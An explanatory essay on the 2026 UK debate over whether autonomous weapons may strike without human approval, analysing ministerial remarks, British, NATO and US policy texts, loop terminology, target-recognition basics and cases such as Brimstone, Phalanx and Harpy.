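# The UK debate over dropping the requirement that humans choose targets

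## What the Financial Times reported in 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used limited versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and drone makers now put image-recognition software into much smaller and cheaper weapons. States disagree about how much a person must still do before such a weapon may kill. Britain's standard since 2022 has been "context-appropriate human involvement", which means that the kind of human control depends on the weapon and its use. The standard comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI, and does not require anyone to approve each strike.

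At the end of May 2026, most likely on Saturday 30 May, the Financial Times published Charles Clover's *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, which reported that British defense ministers were reconsidering whether a human must always choose what a weapon attacks. Clover had spoken to Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, after a drone summit in Riga, which took place on Wednesday 27 May according to the date in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Second Drone Summit held in Riga* (2026). Semafor followed with a newsletter item, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), on the morning of 1 June.

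Clover wrote that ministers were "re-examining" a central ethical constraint of modern warfare, the rule that "lethal weapons systems should always require humans to choose the targets". He added that "some officials are pushing for human involvement to be optional". The subheading limited this to "exceptional circumstances".

Clover did not name or quote these officials, or indicate their number or seniority. Carns is the only defense minister in the article, although the top of the article refers to ministers in the plural. Clover cited a December lecture in London in which a senior military official, also unnamed, warned that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict, but this was a forecast about other countries. He also cited a government review that began in February, but the stated aim of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing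 uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) is a simpler set of regulations that lets equipment arrive faster. He described no draft, timetable or decision. The article is therefore good evidence that people inside the ministry are arguing about human control, but rather weak evidence that anyone has started a formal process to change the 2022 standard.

He did set out the government's existing position, including the statement in its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The legal experts he consulted thought that no specific British commitment explicitly forbids taking humans out of targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could still "place significant pressure on existing legal frameworks". Much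 of the rest of the article covered drone warfare in Ukraine and an accidental Ukrainian strike on a Latvian oil facility on 7 May.

### What Carns said

Carns, a former Marine colonel, entered Parliament in 2024. He had held the armed forces post since September 2025, according to his government biography, *Alistair Carns DSO OBE MC MP*. The Financial Times dated his appointment to 2024, but he was minister for veterans then.

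The order of his remarks matters because several later accounts kept only the end. He began by saying, "I always say there must be a human in the loop." In the strict sense, that means a person must approve each attack before it happens. He then said Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". His reason was that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". He insisted that all this was consistent with current government policy, and said "we'll stick to them" about the rules on autonomous weapons.

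He also told Clover that some British weapons already had a good deal of autonomy, "where missile systems can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He didn't name a missile, but a plausible candidate is Brimstone, an anti-armor missile that can strike without a person approving each target and that Britain is thought to have supplied to Ukraine. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London defense institute RUSI, described it in the institute's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* as a "fire and forget" weapon that can find and kill tanks or other vehicles inside a grid its operators have assigned.

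The 2022 policy partly explains how Carns could talk about removing the human and claim in the same interview that nothing would change. It allows for control through operational parameters, which are limits people set before launch, such as the area or the types of target. A weapon that attacks without anyone's approval at the time can therefore satisfy the policy if the limits are suitable. On this reading, Carns's own norm of always having a human in the loop is stricter than the policy, and his exception would allow roughly what the policy already allows. The exception could go further, but he didn't say what controls he would keep once the human was removed.

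Carns also left open what would make removal "required" and who would decide. "Exceptional circumstances" is Clover's summary, not a phrase he attributed to Carns. The word "ability" also matters because it refers to what the equipment can do. Engineers have to build and test the unsupervised mode long before any emergency, so ministers would face much of the decision when they buy the weapon. But Britain could buy drones capable of attacking unsupervised and keep a standing order against it, and nothing Carns said rules that out.

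Carns made the remark about removing the human to a reporter after his speech in Riga, which makes it poor evidence of an agreed government line. UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit* reports that in the speech he cited 12,000 drones in the air over 24 hours in a single recent battle and £4 billion of British investment in uncrewed systems, and argued for redesigning armies around drones. That account doesn't mention removing the human. The thinking behind the remark was hardly new, however. In a Commons exchange in June 2025, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*, an MP had already quoted the government's Strategic Defence Review as saying that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards".

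### From a remark to a decision

The government's formal statements before and after the article show no change. In *Armed Forces*, a written parliamentary answer of 23 April, Luke Pollard (2026) told MPs that the ministry "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. On 10 June, less than two weeks after the article, the head of the armed forces, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton (2026), said in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that it remained British policy that "humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", above all decisions about lethal force.

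Knighton's sentence is less reassuring than it seems, because a commander can be accountable for a strike even if software picked the target, just as one is accountable for a minefield. He also promised context-appropriate human involvement "in the development of" AI-enabled systems, whereas the 2022 text places it in the weapons themselves. This may only be loose phrasing in a talk to a technology audience. Carns resigned the next day. PoliticsHome's *Armed Forces Minister Resigns Over Defence Spending* (2026) reported that his reasons were defense funding and a bill on the legacy of the Northern Ireland conflict. Autonomous weapons were not among them, but the only minister on record in the story had now left the government.

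Meanwhile, much of the other coverage simplified and exaggerated the story. Semafor wrote that officials were "considering lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets". It attributed the line about adversaries to an unnamed official and left out the sentence about keeping a human in the loop. Readers would reasonably conclude that Britain had such a requirement and that an anonymous insider wanted to remove it. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post of 2 June, reprinted Clover's paragraphs accurately but stopped before Carns's claim to be following existing policy. The headline of Alex Barrientos's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* changed a lack of human approval into a lack of any human involvement. *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026), from the Russian broadcaster RT, went further and reported that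 Carns had argued the rules might need loosening, although he had told the Financial Times that Britain would stick to them. The Greek newspaper To Vima kept the qualification.

By 4 July, *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), on the aviation site MiGFlug, was reporting as fact that the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June committed Britain to some weapons that make targeting decisions without a person authorizing each strike. MiGFlug quoted no wording from the plan. Even if the plan does contain such a commitment, it would not by itself break with a 2022 standard that never required authorization for each strike.

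City AM's *UK defence chief* made the opposite error. It summarized Knighton as promising that Britain would not let AI systems make kill decisions independently, when he had promised human accountability, a weaker commitment.

### The steps of an attack

Most of this confusion comes from treating an attack as one act, when military doctrine divides it into steps. Britain adopts NATO doctrine wherever it can, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's edition of NATO's operations manual. For targets that turn up during an operation, NATO (2016) used the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A slightly simpler version is enough here. Suppose a unit sends an armed drone over a ten-kilometer strip of front to hunt for enemy rocket launchers.

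1. Find: the drone's camera picks up a warm shape under some trees.
2. Identify: a person or a program works out that the shape is a rocket launcher and not a farm truck.
3. Select: the strip holds three launchers and the drone has one warhead, so a person or a program fixes on one particular launcher as the thing to attack.
4. Approve: someone with the authority to do so confirms that the attack may go ahead, having considered, for instance, whether there are civilians in the farmhouse next door.
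5. Engage: the drone dives and the warhead explodes.
6. Assess: the unit checks what it hit and whether it needs to strike again.

NATO's single step "target" covers roughly what this list splits into selecting and approving. The split is useful because software can select a target while a person still approves it. Under NATO's current doctrine, a target can be "any area, structure, object, person, or group of people" against which forces can act to produce some effect, so an officer who picks out the strip of front has, in one sense, already chosen a target before the drone takes off.

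### In, on and out of the loop

The three "loop" phrases describe a person's role in the fourth and fifth steps. With a human in the loop, the drone sends its picture of the launcher to a sergeant and attacks only if she approves. If she hesitates, or if jamming cuts the radio link, the drone does not strike.

With a human on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while the sergeant watches and can stop it. Her screen might show the launcher with a twenty-second countdown and a cancel button. If she does nothing, the strike goes ahead, whereas in the first arrangement it would not. A broken link is also a bigger problem, because the designers must have decided in advance whether the drone then breaks off or continues with no human able to monitor or stop it.

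With a human out of the loop, the sergeant sets the operational parameters and launches the weapon. It may make one attack, only on rocket launchers, inside the strip and within the next forty minutes. After launch, no person approves the attack or can stop it. Semafor noted that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Carns probably meant cases like this by "when required", though he gave no example. An autonomous weapon, as defined at the start, does not need a person's approval to attack, whether a human is on the loop or out of it.

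Ordinary usage is looser. Joshua Keating suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that people who call for a human in the loop, at least over nuclear weapons, are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer warning of American missiles and did not pass it on. In its technical sense, the phrase means only that a person approves the attack before it happens. People still make some of the decisions when they are "out of the loop". In the example, someone chose the strip, the type of target and the forty minutes, and decided to launch.

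The phrases in Clover's article describe changes to different steps among these. His headline is about approval, which an army could drop while the sergeant still watches and can cancel the attack. His opening sentence is about choosing targets, which software could do by proposing one launcher for her to approve. If the officials who want "human involvement" to be optional mean it literally, they would also give up the limits set before launch, which would directly contradict the 2022 standard. Carns's exception removes both the approval and the power to cancel, though he says it leaves the rules in place. It is therefore unclear which human act British forces would no longer require: selecting the particular launcher, approving the attack on it, watching with the power to stop it, or setting the limits within which the drone hunts.

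## What British policy requires of humans

British policy does not require any one of these acts for every weapon. In its 2022 policy, the UK Ministry of Defence required context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It gave two ways to meet this standard: people can supervise the weapon in real time, or they can control it by setting its "operational parameters" in advance.

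For the drone that hunts rocket launchers, the sergeant could watch and cancel attacks, or an officer could set the limits before launch with nobody watching afterwards. Either could satisfy the policy. Having the sergeant approve each attack would also satisfy it, as a strict kind of supervision, but the passage doesn't require this.

The ministry defended this looser arrangement, writing that people can control such systems rigorously "without always requiring some form of real-time human supervision" and that insisting on supervision may needlessly limit a weapon. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defenses may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react. This is about the easiest case for an unsupervised weapon, because the target is a machine flying at the ship, usually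 over open water. But the policy does not restrict unsupervised weapons to missile defense.

Other passages favour human involvement. The ministry doubts that a "more autonomous" weapon is necessarily a "more capable" one, and its default is to pair people with machines. It wants officials to decide the right degree of autonomy case by case. An annex of ethical principles for all military AI adds that "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". Under the same principle, the official answerable for a system should accept it only if satisfied that the control available matches the risks. An official could cite these passages to reject a weapon with poorly set limits, but they would be weak grounds for rejecting one only because nobody approves its strikes.

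### What "fully autonomous" means in British usage

In Annex C of the policy, which covers lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry calls it "not acceptable" for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The ministry also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, a pledge that Clover cited from a later document. The ministry's panel of ethics advisers helped with the general principles but had no part in this policy on lethal weapons.

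The annex never quite defines "fully autonomous". In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that work without such involvement or "outside of human responsibility and accountability", and said that no state should develop or deploy them.

That definition makes the pledge close to circular, because a weapon counts as fully autonomous only if it fails the British standard, and Britain promises to have no weapons that fail it. The launcher-hunting drone could attack with nobody watching and still not count as "fully autonomous", so long as its limits suited the place and the task. Most people who hear a minister say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons will assume that this rules out much more than it does.

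In one sentence, the submission goes further and says that human involvement "must result in meaningful human control". Many states and campaigners use that phrase for a rule under which people must understand, direct and limit each use of force. The government uses it for control "sufficient to satisfy our policies, ethical principles and obligations under IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the laws of war). Defining what policy requires by reference to "our policies" is again circular, though the reference to the law is not.

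Even so, the wording requires human involvement to achieve meaningful control, so a given arrangement could fall short. In the House of Lords in April 2024, a defense minister promised "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control", as if the first guaranteed the second (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The written version is the better standard for holding the ministry to account.

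### The older definition

Britain used to define autonomy very differently. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes a 2017 manual on unmanned aircraft in which the ministry defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system, like a good junior officer, could be told that the enemy must not use a bridge and work out alone how to prevent it. A drone that only recognizes rocket launchers and dives on one falls far short of this definition.

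The usual definition is much broader. The US Department of Defense, for example, includes any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. Missile interceptors and even landmines arguably fit that description. Lundgren and Wood think Britain designed its strict definition for a political purpose, so that the government could reject autonomous weapons while hardly any real weapon counted as one. They offer no evidence of what the drafters intended, but the effect is clear, because the same manual declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

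In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI urged the government to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with the rest of the world's. Army Technology reported the committee's warning that Britain could stumble through a "semantic haze" into dangerous territory. That summer *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the British campaign group Article 36 (which shares its name with the treaty clause on weapons reviews), found "some welcome flexibility" in a new ministry paper on human-machine teams and credited pressure from civil society and Parliament for the change. By 2022, Lundgren and Wood note, the ministry had softened the wording in its air power doctrine, though not as far as the American version.

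Some of the old definition remains in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal rulebook better known as JSP 936. It describes an autonomous system as "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". This is an improvement, because the machine no longer has to understand anything. But the rulebook still contrasts autonomous systems with "automated" ones, which only perform pre-programmed actions. A ship's gun that picks out and fires at missiles by fixed rules could therefore count as automated, even though it selects and engages targets by itself. This matters less than it did in 2017, because JSP 936 covers military AI with any degree of autonomy and doesn't use its definition to identify a class of forbidden weapons.

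### The Lords committee and the government's reply

A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It complained that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon at all. In oral evidence to Parliament, one witness called the government "a bit of an international outlier" on the definition, but thought its policy as a whole was a good start. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, recommended a definition aligned with those of allies such as the United States, and wanted the government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions were already in wide use. Another witness, also in oral evidence, offered a definition that covers warships' air defenses and treats a mine as a "very rudimentary autonomous weapon system".

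As these witnesses pointed out, a government that accepts it already owns autonomous weapons can no longer answer questions about them by denying that it has any. It has to explain which ones are acceptable and why.

The committee proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack a target with lethal force without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification or engagement. The launcher-hunting drone would be fully autonomous under the committee's definition, but not under the government's if its limits were suitable.

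Ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, and *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gave two main reasons. The first was that campaigners and some states tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning the weapons it covers. The government called this "a threat to UK Defence interests", especially with Russia at war in Ukraine. The second was that the proposed definitions considered what a weapon might do at one stage of its life and ignored the controls on it at other stages. A ban could therefore cover a system that was theoretically able to act autonomously, even if its operators had locked it out of all autonomous behavior.

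The objection about controls is fair in that no definition can settle whether a particular use is lawful, but the committee had not claimed that one could. The government also accepted that the committee was not seeking a ban, and the United States has a broad definition without having banned the weapons it covers. The worry about a treaty seems to have mattered more. The government wrote in the same passage that Britain must keep its "freedom of action", so at least some of the vagueness in British policy is deliberate.

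Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2026 the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, in which Britain takes part, agreed on a definition of these weapons that, according to Lundgren and Wood, largely matches the American one. The definition settles which weapons the states are discussing, but not how much human involvement Britain requires.

### Is the standard too vague to apply?

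The Lords committee thought "context-appropriate" control hard to define because it depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator understands it, and where, when and for how long it operates. In the week the policy came out, the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign had welcomed the admission that there was a line machines should not cross, but said in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* that the policy "lacks detail". In September 2022, a member of the Lords asked what plans the government had to elaborate on "context-appropriate", so that officers would have guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

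In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the UK Government listed factors that make up the context, including the purpose, the surroundings, the likely threats and the risk that the system does not behave as intended. It suggested that a fight at sea or a high-speed air defense system might warrant more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". This comparison is sensible, and it is the closest the government has come to publishing a ranking of contexts. But it leaves out the many situations in between, including the strip of front in the drone example, with its soldiers, rocket launchers and farmhouse.

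JSP 936, the rulebook that followed in November 2024, deals mainly with who must decide and what they must write down. For each agreed use of a system, the team responsible must state where humans are involved and who is accountable, and review this if the use changes. The team must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and limit its behavior, for instance by area, time or function. It must also analyze how work is divided between people and software, and show that humans remain "accountable for, and in control of, the effects of the system".

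The use of AI in "kinetic effects", the military term for physical force, gets special attention, and riskier projects go to the ministry's central AI policy unit. A case with a "critical" ethical risk needs approval from the second permanent secretary, who is a civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. A weapon that attacks without human approval could therefore pass this check without a minister seeing it, though it would still need the separate legal review that every new weapon must have.

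JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that such a list is impossible because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It concedes that some ideas may never be made safe and ethical, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could make any given concept so by following the process. This is rather optimistic for a rule meant to stop some weapons from being built. JSP 936 is also less strict than its frequent use of "must" suggests. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk.

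Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, identified eight areas of difficulty in putting JSP 936 into practice, including what counts as adequate evidence and how people and AI work together. They regard JSP 936 as a sound foundation that still needs better methods and guidance. The ministry planned a second part with detailed guidance, including a framework for rating ethical risk, but it does not seem to be public.

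### What government scientists would add

The most concrete account of what the standard might mean is *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They stress that the paper is not ministry policy. They treat human control as something people build up over a system's whole life, through its design, testing and legal review, operator training, mission planning and the inquiry afterwards. Giving the operator a cancel button is only one part of this, and sometimes not a very useful one.

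Drawing on NATO research, they break control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or through limits set in advance
- enough time to decide and act
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's own state and the reasons for its recommendations
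- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Boardman and McNeish also explain that live supervision can fail because an enemy jams the link, the weapon has to react too fast, there are more weapons than people to watch them, or there is too much information for anyone to take in. "Prior" control, meaning decisions that people make before the weapon acts, may then be the only kind available. They say it is meaningful only if people think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand. In the drone's case, those would include an ambulance parked beside the launcher or a crew trying to surrender.

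The forty-minute drone does well on some of the six dimensions and badly on others. The officer has plenty of time before launch and can set whatever limits the software allows, but her understanding of the situation is best when the drone takes off and gets worse from then on. Under Boardman and McNeish's sample design requirements, operators need information about the "likely future situation during which the system will act outside of human supervision". An officer might be able to predict the situation forty minutes ahead on a static front with no civilians left, but might not manage even five minutes in a busy town.

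This is a usable way to think about operational parameters, and much more informative than the phrase "context-appropriate", but it gives no thresholds. The sample requirements call for "sufficient time" and "sufficiently accurate" understanding, with the key words in square brackets for each project to replace with its own figures. The paper acknowledges that much more work is needed on methods.

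The charge of vagueness is therefore partly right. The ministry has a decent reason not to publish a single threshold, since the same drone could be acceptable over a trench line and reckless over a market. The standard also has some force inside the ministry, where someone has to decide, record the reasons and answer for them. But outsiders cannot use it to tell whether a particular weapon complies, and Parliament cannot easily show that the ministry has broken it. The ministry could partly fix this without revealing secrets, for example by publishing a few invented cases and stating which limits would and would not be enough in each.

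### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The government does not appear to have replaced any of these policies. Its website still listed the 2022 policy in March 2026, labelled as dating from Boris Johnson's Conservative government, and the Labour minister Luke Pollard repeated the policy's central standard to Parliament in April. An article from techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, still treated JSP 936 as the framework in force on 22 May, about a week before the Financial Times story. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, also calls JSP 936 the ministry's AI directive.

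JSP 936 is supposed to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The ministry does not seem to have published a new edition, although the government has promised a wider policy framework. The 2022 and 2024 texts are still the right ones for judging Carns's claim that taking the human out of the loop would be consistent with policy.

### Three changes that the texts treat differently

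"Dropping the requirement" could mean three things. Britain could stop requiring a person to approve each strike. It could allow attacks on people by weapons similar to those that already strike missiles without such approval. Or it could end human involvement altogether.

Ending approval of each strike would need no new policy, because none of these texts requires such approval. Removing the sergeant's power to cancel would not need one either, since the 2022 policy accepts limits set in advance as an alternative to supervision. The ministry would still have to establish, for each weapon and each use, that the limits gave people enough control. Commanders may well require approval in their own orders, and a change of this kind would appear in those orders, which the public is unlikely to see.

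The 2022 policy has no separate rule for attacks on people. It refers simply to "targets", whether they are missiles, vehicles or human beings, so it does not forbid such attacks. The closest it comes is an ethical principle that the ministry must treat everyone its AI affects with respect, including the "targets of military action", and JSP 936 tells project teams to assess the effects on them. The distinction between attacking vehicles and attacking people is already unclear in practice, because Brimstone, the anti-armor missile that can find tanks inside an assigned grid, also kills their crews.

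Software that targets individual soldiers would go much further than missile defense, because it would have to distinguish fighters from civilians. Moving from one to the other would be a new context under JSP 936, so human control would have to be examined again. It would surely also count as one of the "novel and contentious applications" that the rulebook singles out. Officials could well refuse, but they could also agree, and Britain would then have made what many people would consider the most serious change in this debate without changing its published policy.

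Giving up human involvement altogether would contradict all of these texts. Annex C calls it unacceptable, the UN submission says no state should do it, and JSP 936 says there must "always" be context-appropriate involvement. Taken literally, it is hardly possible, since somebody has to build the weapon and send it out. A more realistic danger is that the ministry might count the engineers' choices and the decision to buy the weapon as the human involvement, and require very little when the weapon is used. The texts rule this out too. The UK government told the UN that people must be involved in both "the development and use" of weapons, and JSP 936 requires meaningful control over a system's "operation and effects". A drone released with a description of its target but no limit on where or how long it may search would not meet these requirements, however carefully it was designed. To field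 it openly, ministers would have to replace the 2022 standard and go back on what Britain told the UN.

Carns's claim of consistency is correct if he meant "out of the loop" in its technical sense, with suitable limits still in place. On paper, it would also be correct for some weapons that attack people. It cannot be correct for what the officials who want human involvement to be "optional" are seeking, if they mean that literally.

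His phrase "when required" is also a problem because the policy has no exception for emergencies. JSP 936 requires teams to analyze the human role "across all modes of function and levels of autonomy", so they have to work out suitable limits for a drone's unsupervised mode before any commander switches it on. A British drone that lost its radio link could comply if it went on attacking within limits someone had chosen for that situation, but not if it did so because nobody had considered what it should do or because a commander under pressure had lifted the limits.

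## What counts as choosing a target

A drone that attacks after its radio link fails might hit a launcher that the sergeant had already picked out on her screen, or one that no person has ever seen. British policy could allow both. But a human selected the target only in the first case. Public arguments about whether "humans choose the targets" tend to run together three questions:

- Who fixed the type of target?
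- Who fixed the particular object?
- Who could still stop the attack?

An officer chose the type of target for the drone that hunts rocket launchers unsupervised, but software picks the particular launcher, and nobody can stop the attack. If Britain stopped requiring humans to choose targets, it would most likely let software pick the particular object within a type that people had chosen. Letting software choose the type as well would be much more radical. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) comes close to recommending this. It anticipates drones that receive a goal and work out for themselves how to achieve it, though it acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded one that does so from start to finish.

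When software proposes a launcher as a target and a sergeant approves it, both contribute to the choice of that particular object, although her contribution may be small if she approves every proposal within seconds.

### How a weapon picks out an object

Engineers call the process automatic target recognition, and it starts with a sensor. A camera supplies a grid of brightness values, an infrared camera does the same for heat, and a radar supplies the strength and timing of echoes. Some munitions have only a receiver that detects the pulses of an enemy radar.

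Older weapons compare their sensor readings with stored signatures, which are measurements typical of a certain kind of target. For a radar transmitter, the signature might be the frequency and spacing of its pulses. For a tank, it might be the pattern of strong echoes from metal surfaces of a certain size. The software accepts an object as a target if the readings are close enough to a stored signature, and an engineer can usually work out afterwards why it did.

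Newer drones often use a trained image classifier instead. Engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. In flight, the network draws boxes around objects in the camera image and gives each one a label and a score, such as "rocket launcher, 0.93". Nobody has written down what a launcher looks like, so it is hard to predict which unfamiliar objects will score highly. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) warned that people may be unable to fully understand how some of these systems reach their outputs, and that their reliability depends on how representative and accurate the training data are. For example, a network trained only on pictures of launchers in summer may do badly in snow.

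The software then needs a confidence threshold, a score below which it ignores the object. This example uses invented numbers. If the strip holds the three launchers and 60 farm trucks of a similar size, a low threshold might accept 90% of launchers and 5% of trucks. On average, that is 2.7 launchers and 3 trucks, so more than half the accepted objects are trucks. A higher threshold might accept 60% of launchers and 0.5% of trucks, or 1.8 launchers and 0.3 trucks on average. Only one accepted object in seven is then a truck, but the drone misses more launchers.

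A score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance that the object is a launcher, because that chance also depends on how many trucks are in the area. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many trucks to risk hitting for each launcher. That person may well be an engineer who has never heard of this part of the front.

If several objects pass the threshold, the software selects a target by applying some rule, such as taking the nearest or the one highest on a priority list. The weapon then locks on, which means it tracks that object from frame to frame and steers towards it. If a missile locks on before launch, the pilot can check what it has locked on to, but if it locks on after launch, often nobody sees the object.

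### What limits on area, time and type can do

Limits narrow the set of things the weapon could hit. Suppose the officer has good reason to think that all three launchers are in one two-kilometer stretch, and restricts the drone to it. If the trucks are spread evenly, only 12 are now inside the limits. Even at the low threshold, the software will accept an average of 0.6 trucks and 2.7 launchers, so fewer than one in five accepted objects is a truck. The officer gets most of the benefit of the higher threshold without missing any more launchers, but she can do this only because she has good information about where the launchers are.

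A time limit helps because vehicles keep driving in, so the officer's knowledge goes out of date. A limit on the type of target excludes the farmhouse, but only as reliably as the software can recognize launchers. Limiting the drone to one attack caps the damage from a mistake but doesn't make a mistake less likely.

None of these limits can protect a truck that is in the area during the forty minutes if the software misclassifies it as a launcher. Area limits also depend on the weapon's ability to track its position, which the enemy can disrupt by jamming satellite navigation.

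### Five hard cases

| Weapon | Who fixed the type? | Who fixed the particular object? | Who could still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank landmine | Its designers, as a minimum weight | No person; the mine reacts to whatever presses on it | Nobody, once the soldiers who laid it have left |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Engineers and the ship's crew | The gun's software | The crew, for a few seconds |
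| Brimstone missile searching an area | The people who programmed the search | The missile's software | Nobody |
| Loitering munition with a list of target types | The people who wrote the list | The munition's software | An operator, if there is a working link |
| Drone that loses its link after a person picks the target | A person | The same person | Nobody |

A landmine has no AI and only a rudimentary sensor, yet no human decides which particular object it destroys. An anti-tank mine cannot distinguish a tank from a heavily loaded truck. It stays where soldiers put it, which limits the area it can affect, but it has no time limit unless it has a self-destruct timer. Mines can therefore kill people long after a war ends.

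Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-fire gun that Britain and many other countries use as a ship's last defense against missiles. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology cites an estimate that 89 countries have automatic air defenses of some kind. The gun's radar searches for objects approaching the ship at a speed and on a course typical of a missile. The crew can stop the gun from firing, but they don't pick out the object and have very little time to examine it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on an American frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and several rounds hit the battleship. People had chosen a sensible type of target, but the gun fired at a decoy cloud that resembled it on radar.

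Brimstone is the British missile that best fits Carns's remark about missiles that find their own targets, because it can search for vehicles inside an assigned area. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology attributes this search mode to the Dual Mode version. The missile's radar compares echoes with stored signatures of armored vehicles and ignores those that don't match.

The main alternative is Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile that also identifies its target near the end of its flight. It compares the view from its camera with a stored picture of the specific building or bridge that planners picked before launch. Carns's word "identify" could describe either missile, but if he meant Storm Shadow, his example had little to do with machines choosing targets.

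The dual-mode version of Brimstone can also follow a laser that someone points at a particular vehicle. A person then chooses the vehicle and can usually move the laser away if a bus appears. British forces first used this version in combat in Afghanistan in 2009. It therefore matters which mode they may use, and where, as well as whether Britain owns a missile that selects its own targets.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to the Lords committee on AI in weapons, discusses the Israeli-made Harpy, which searches for enemy radar signals and crashes into their source. It needs no link to an operator, but it can operate only for a set time and within a set area. Enemark doesn't think these limits are enough for meaningful human control. The Harpy attacks only radars,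 but it is apparently not designed to call off an attack if people unexpectedly come close to one. A longer list of target types would make things worse, because each added type has lookalikes that the weapon could attack by mistake.

The drone that loses its link is the easiest of the five cases to judge. A person chose the launcher and approved the attack, then lost the ability to call it off, as a gunner does on firing a shell. But if the link fails before anyone has picked a target and the drone keeps searching, the case is much closer to the Harpy. And if the drone's tracker loses the launcher behind smoke and locks on to a different one, the software has selected a new target, whatever the sergeant intended.

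Phalanx's crew can stop an attack on an object they didn't choose, while the sergeant chose the object the drone will attack but cannot stop the attack. A rule that humans must choose the targets would forbid automatic fire from Phalanx and allow the drone to finish its attack. A rule that a human must always be able to intervene would allow the first and forbid the second.

### American, Red Cross and UN definitions

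The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, gives the most detailed official answer. It defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. So if a person chooses only the model and the weapon finds the tanks, the weapon has selected the targets and counts as autonomous.

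Under this definition, the Harpy is autonomous, and so is Phalanx in its automatic mode, even though the crew can override it. The lost-link drone is semi-autonomous because it only homes in on a target that an operator selected. The Department of Defense excludes landmines from the directive.

The same Brimstone missile, running the same software, could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending only on what the pilot knows when firing it. The department treats "fire and forget" missiles, including those that lock on after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. If a pilot sees a column of tanks on a road and fires several Brimstones at it, the missiles would probably count as semi-autonomous, even though software decides which tank each one hits. If the pilot instead sends them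 to search a valley where there may be tanks, they would count as autonomous.

The classification matters because an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Phalanx-type defenses are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment ("materiel"). The exemption doesn't cover autonomous weapons that attack people, so US policy distinguishes between people and objects, which Britain's 2022 policy does not. The department also requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator.

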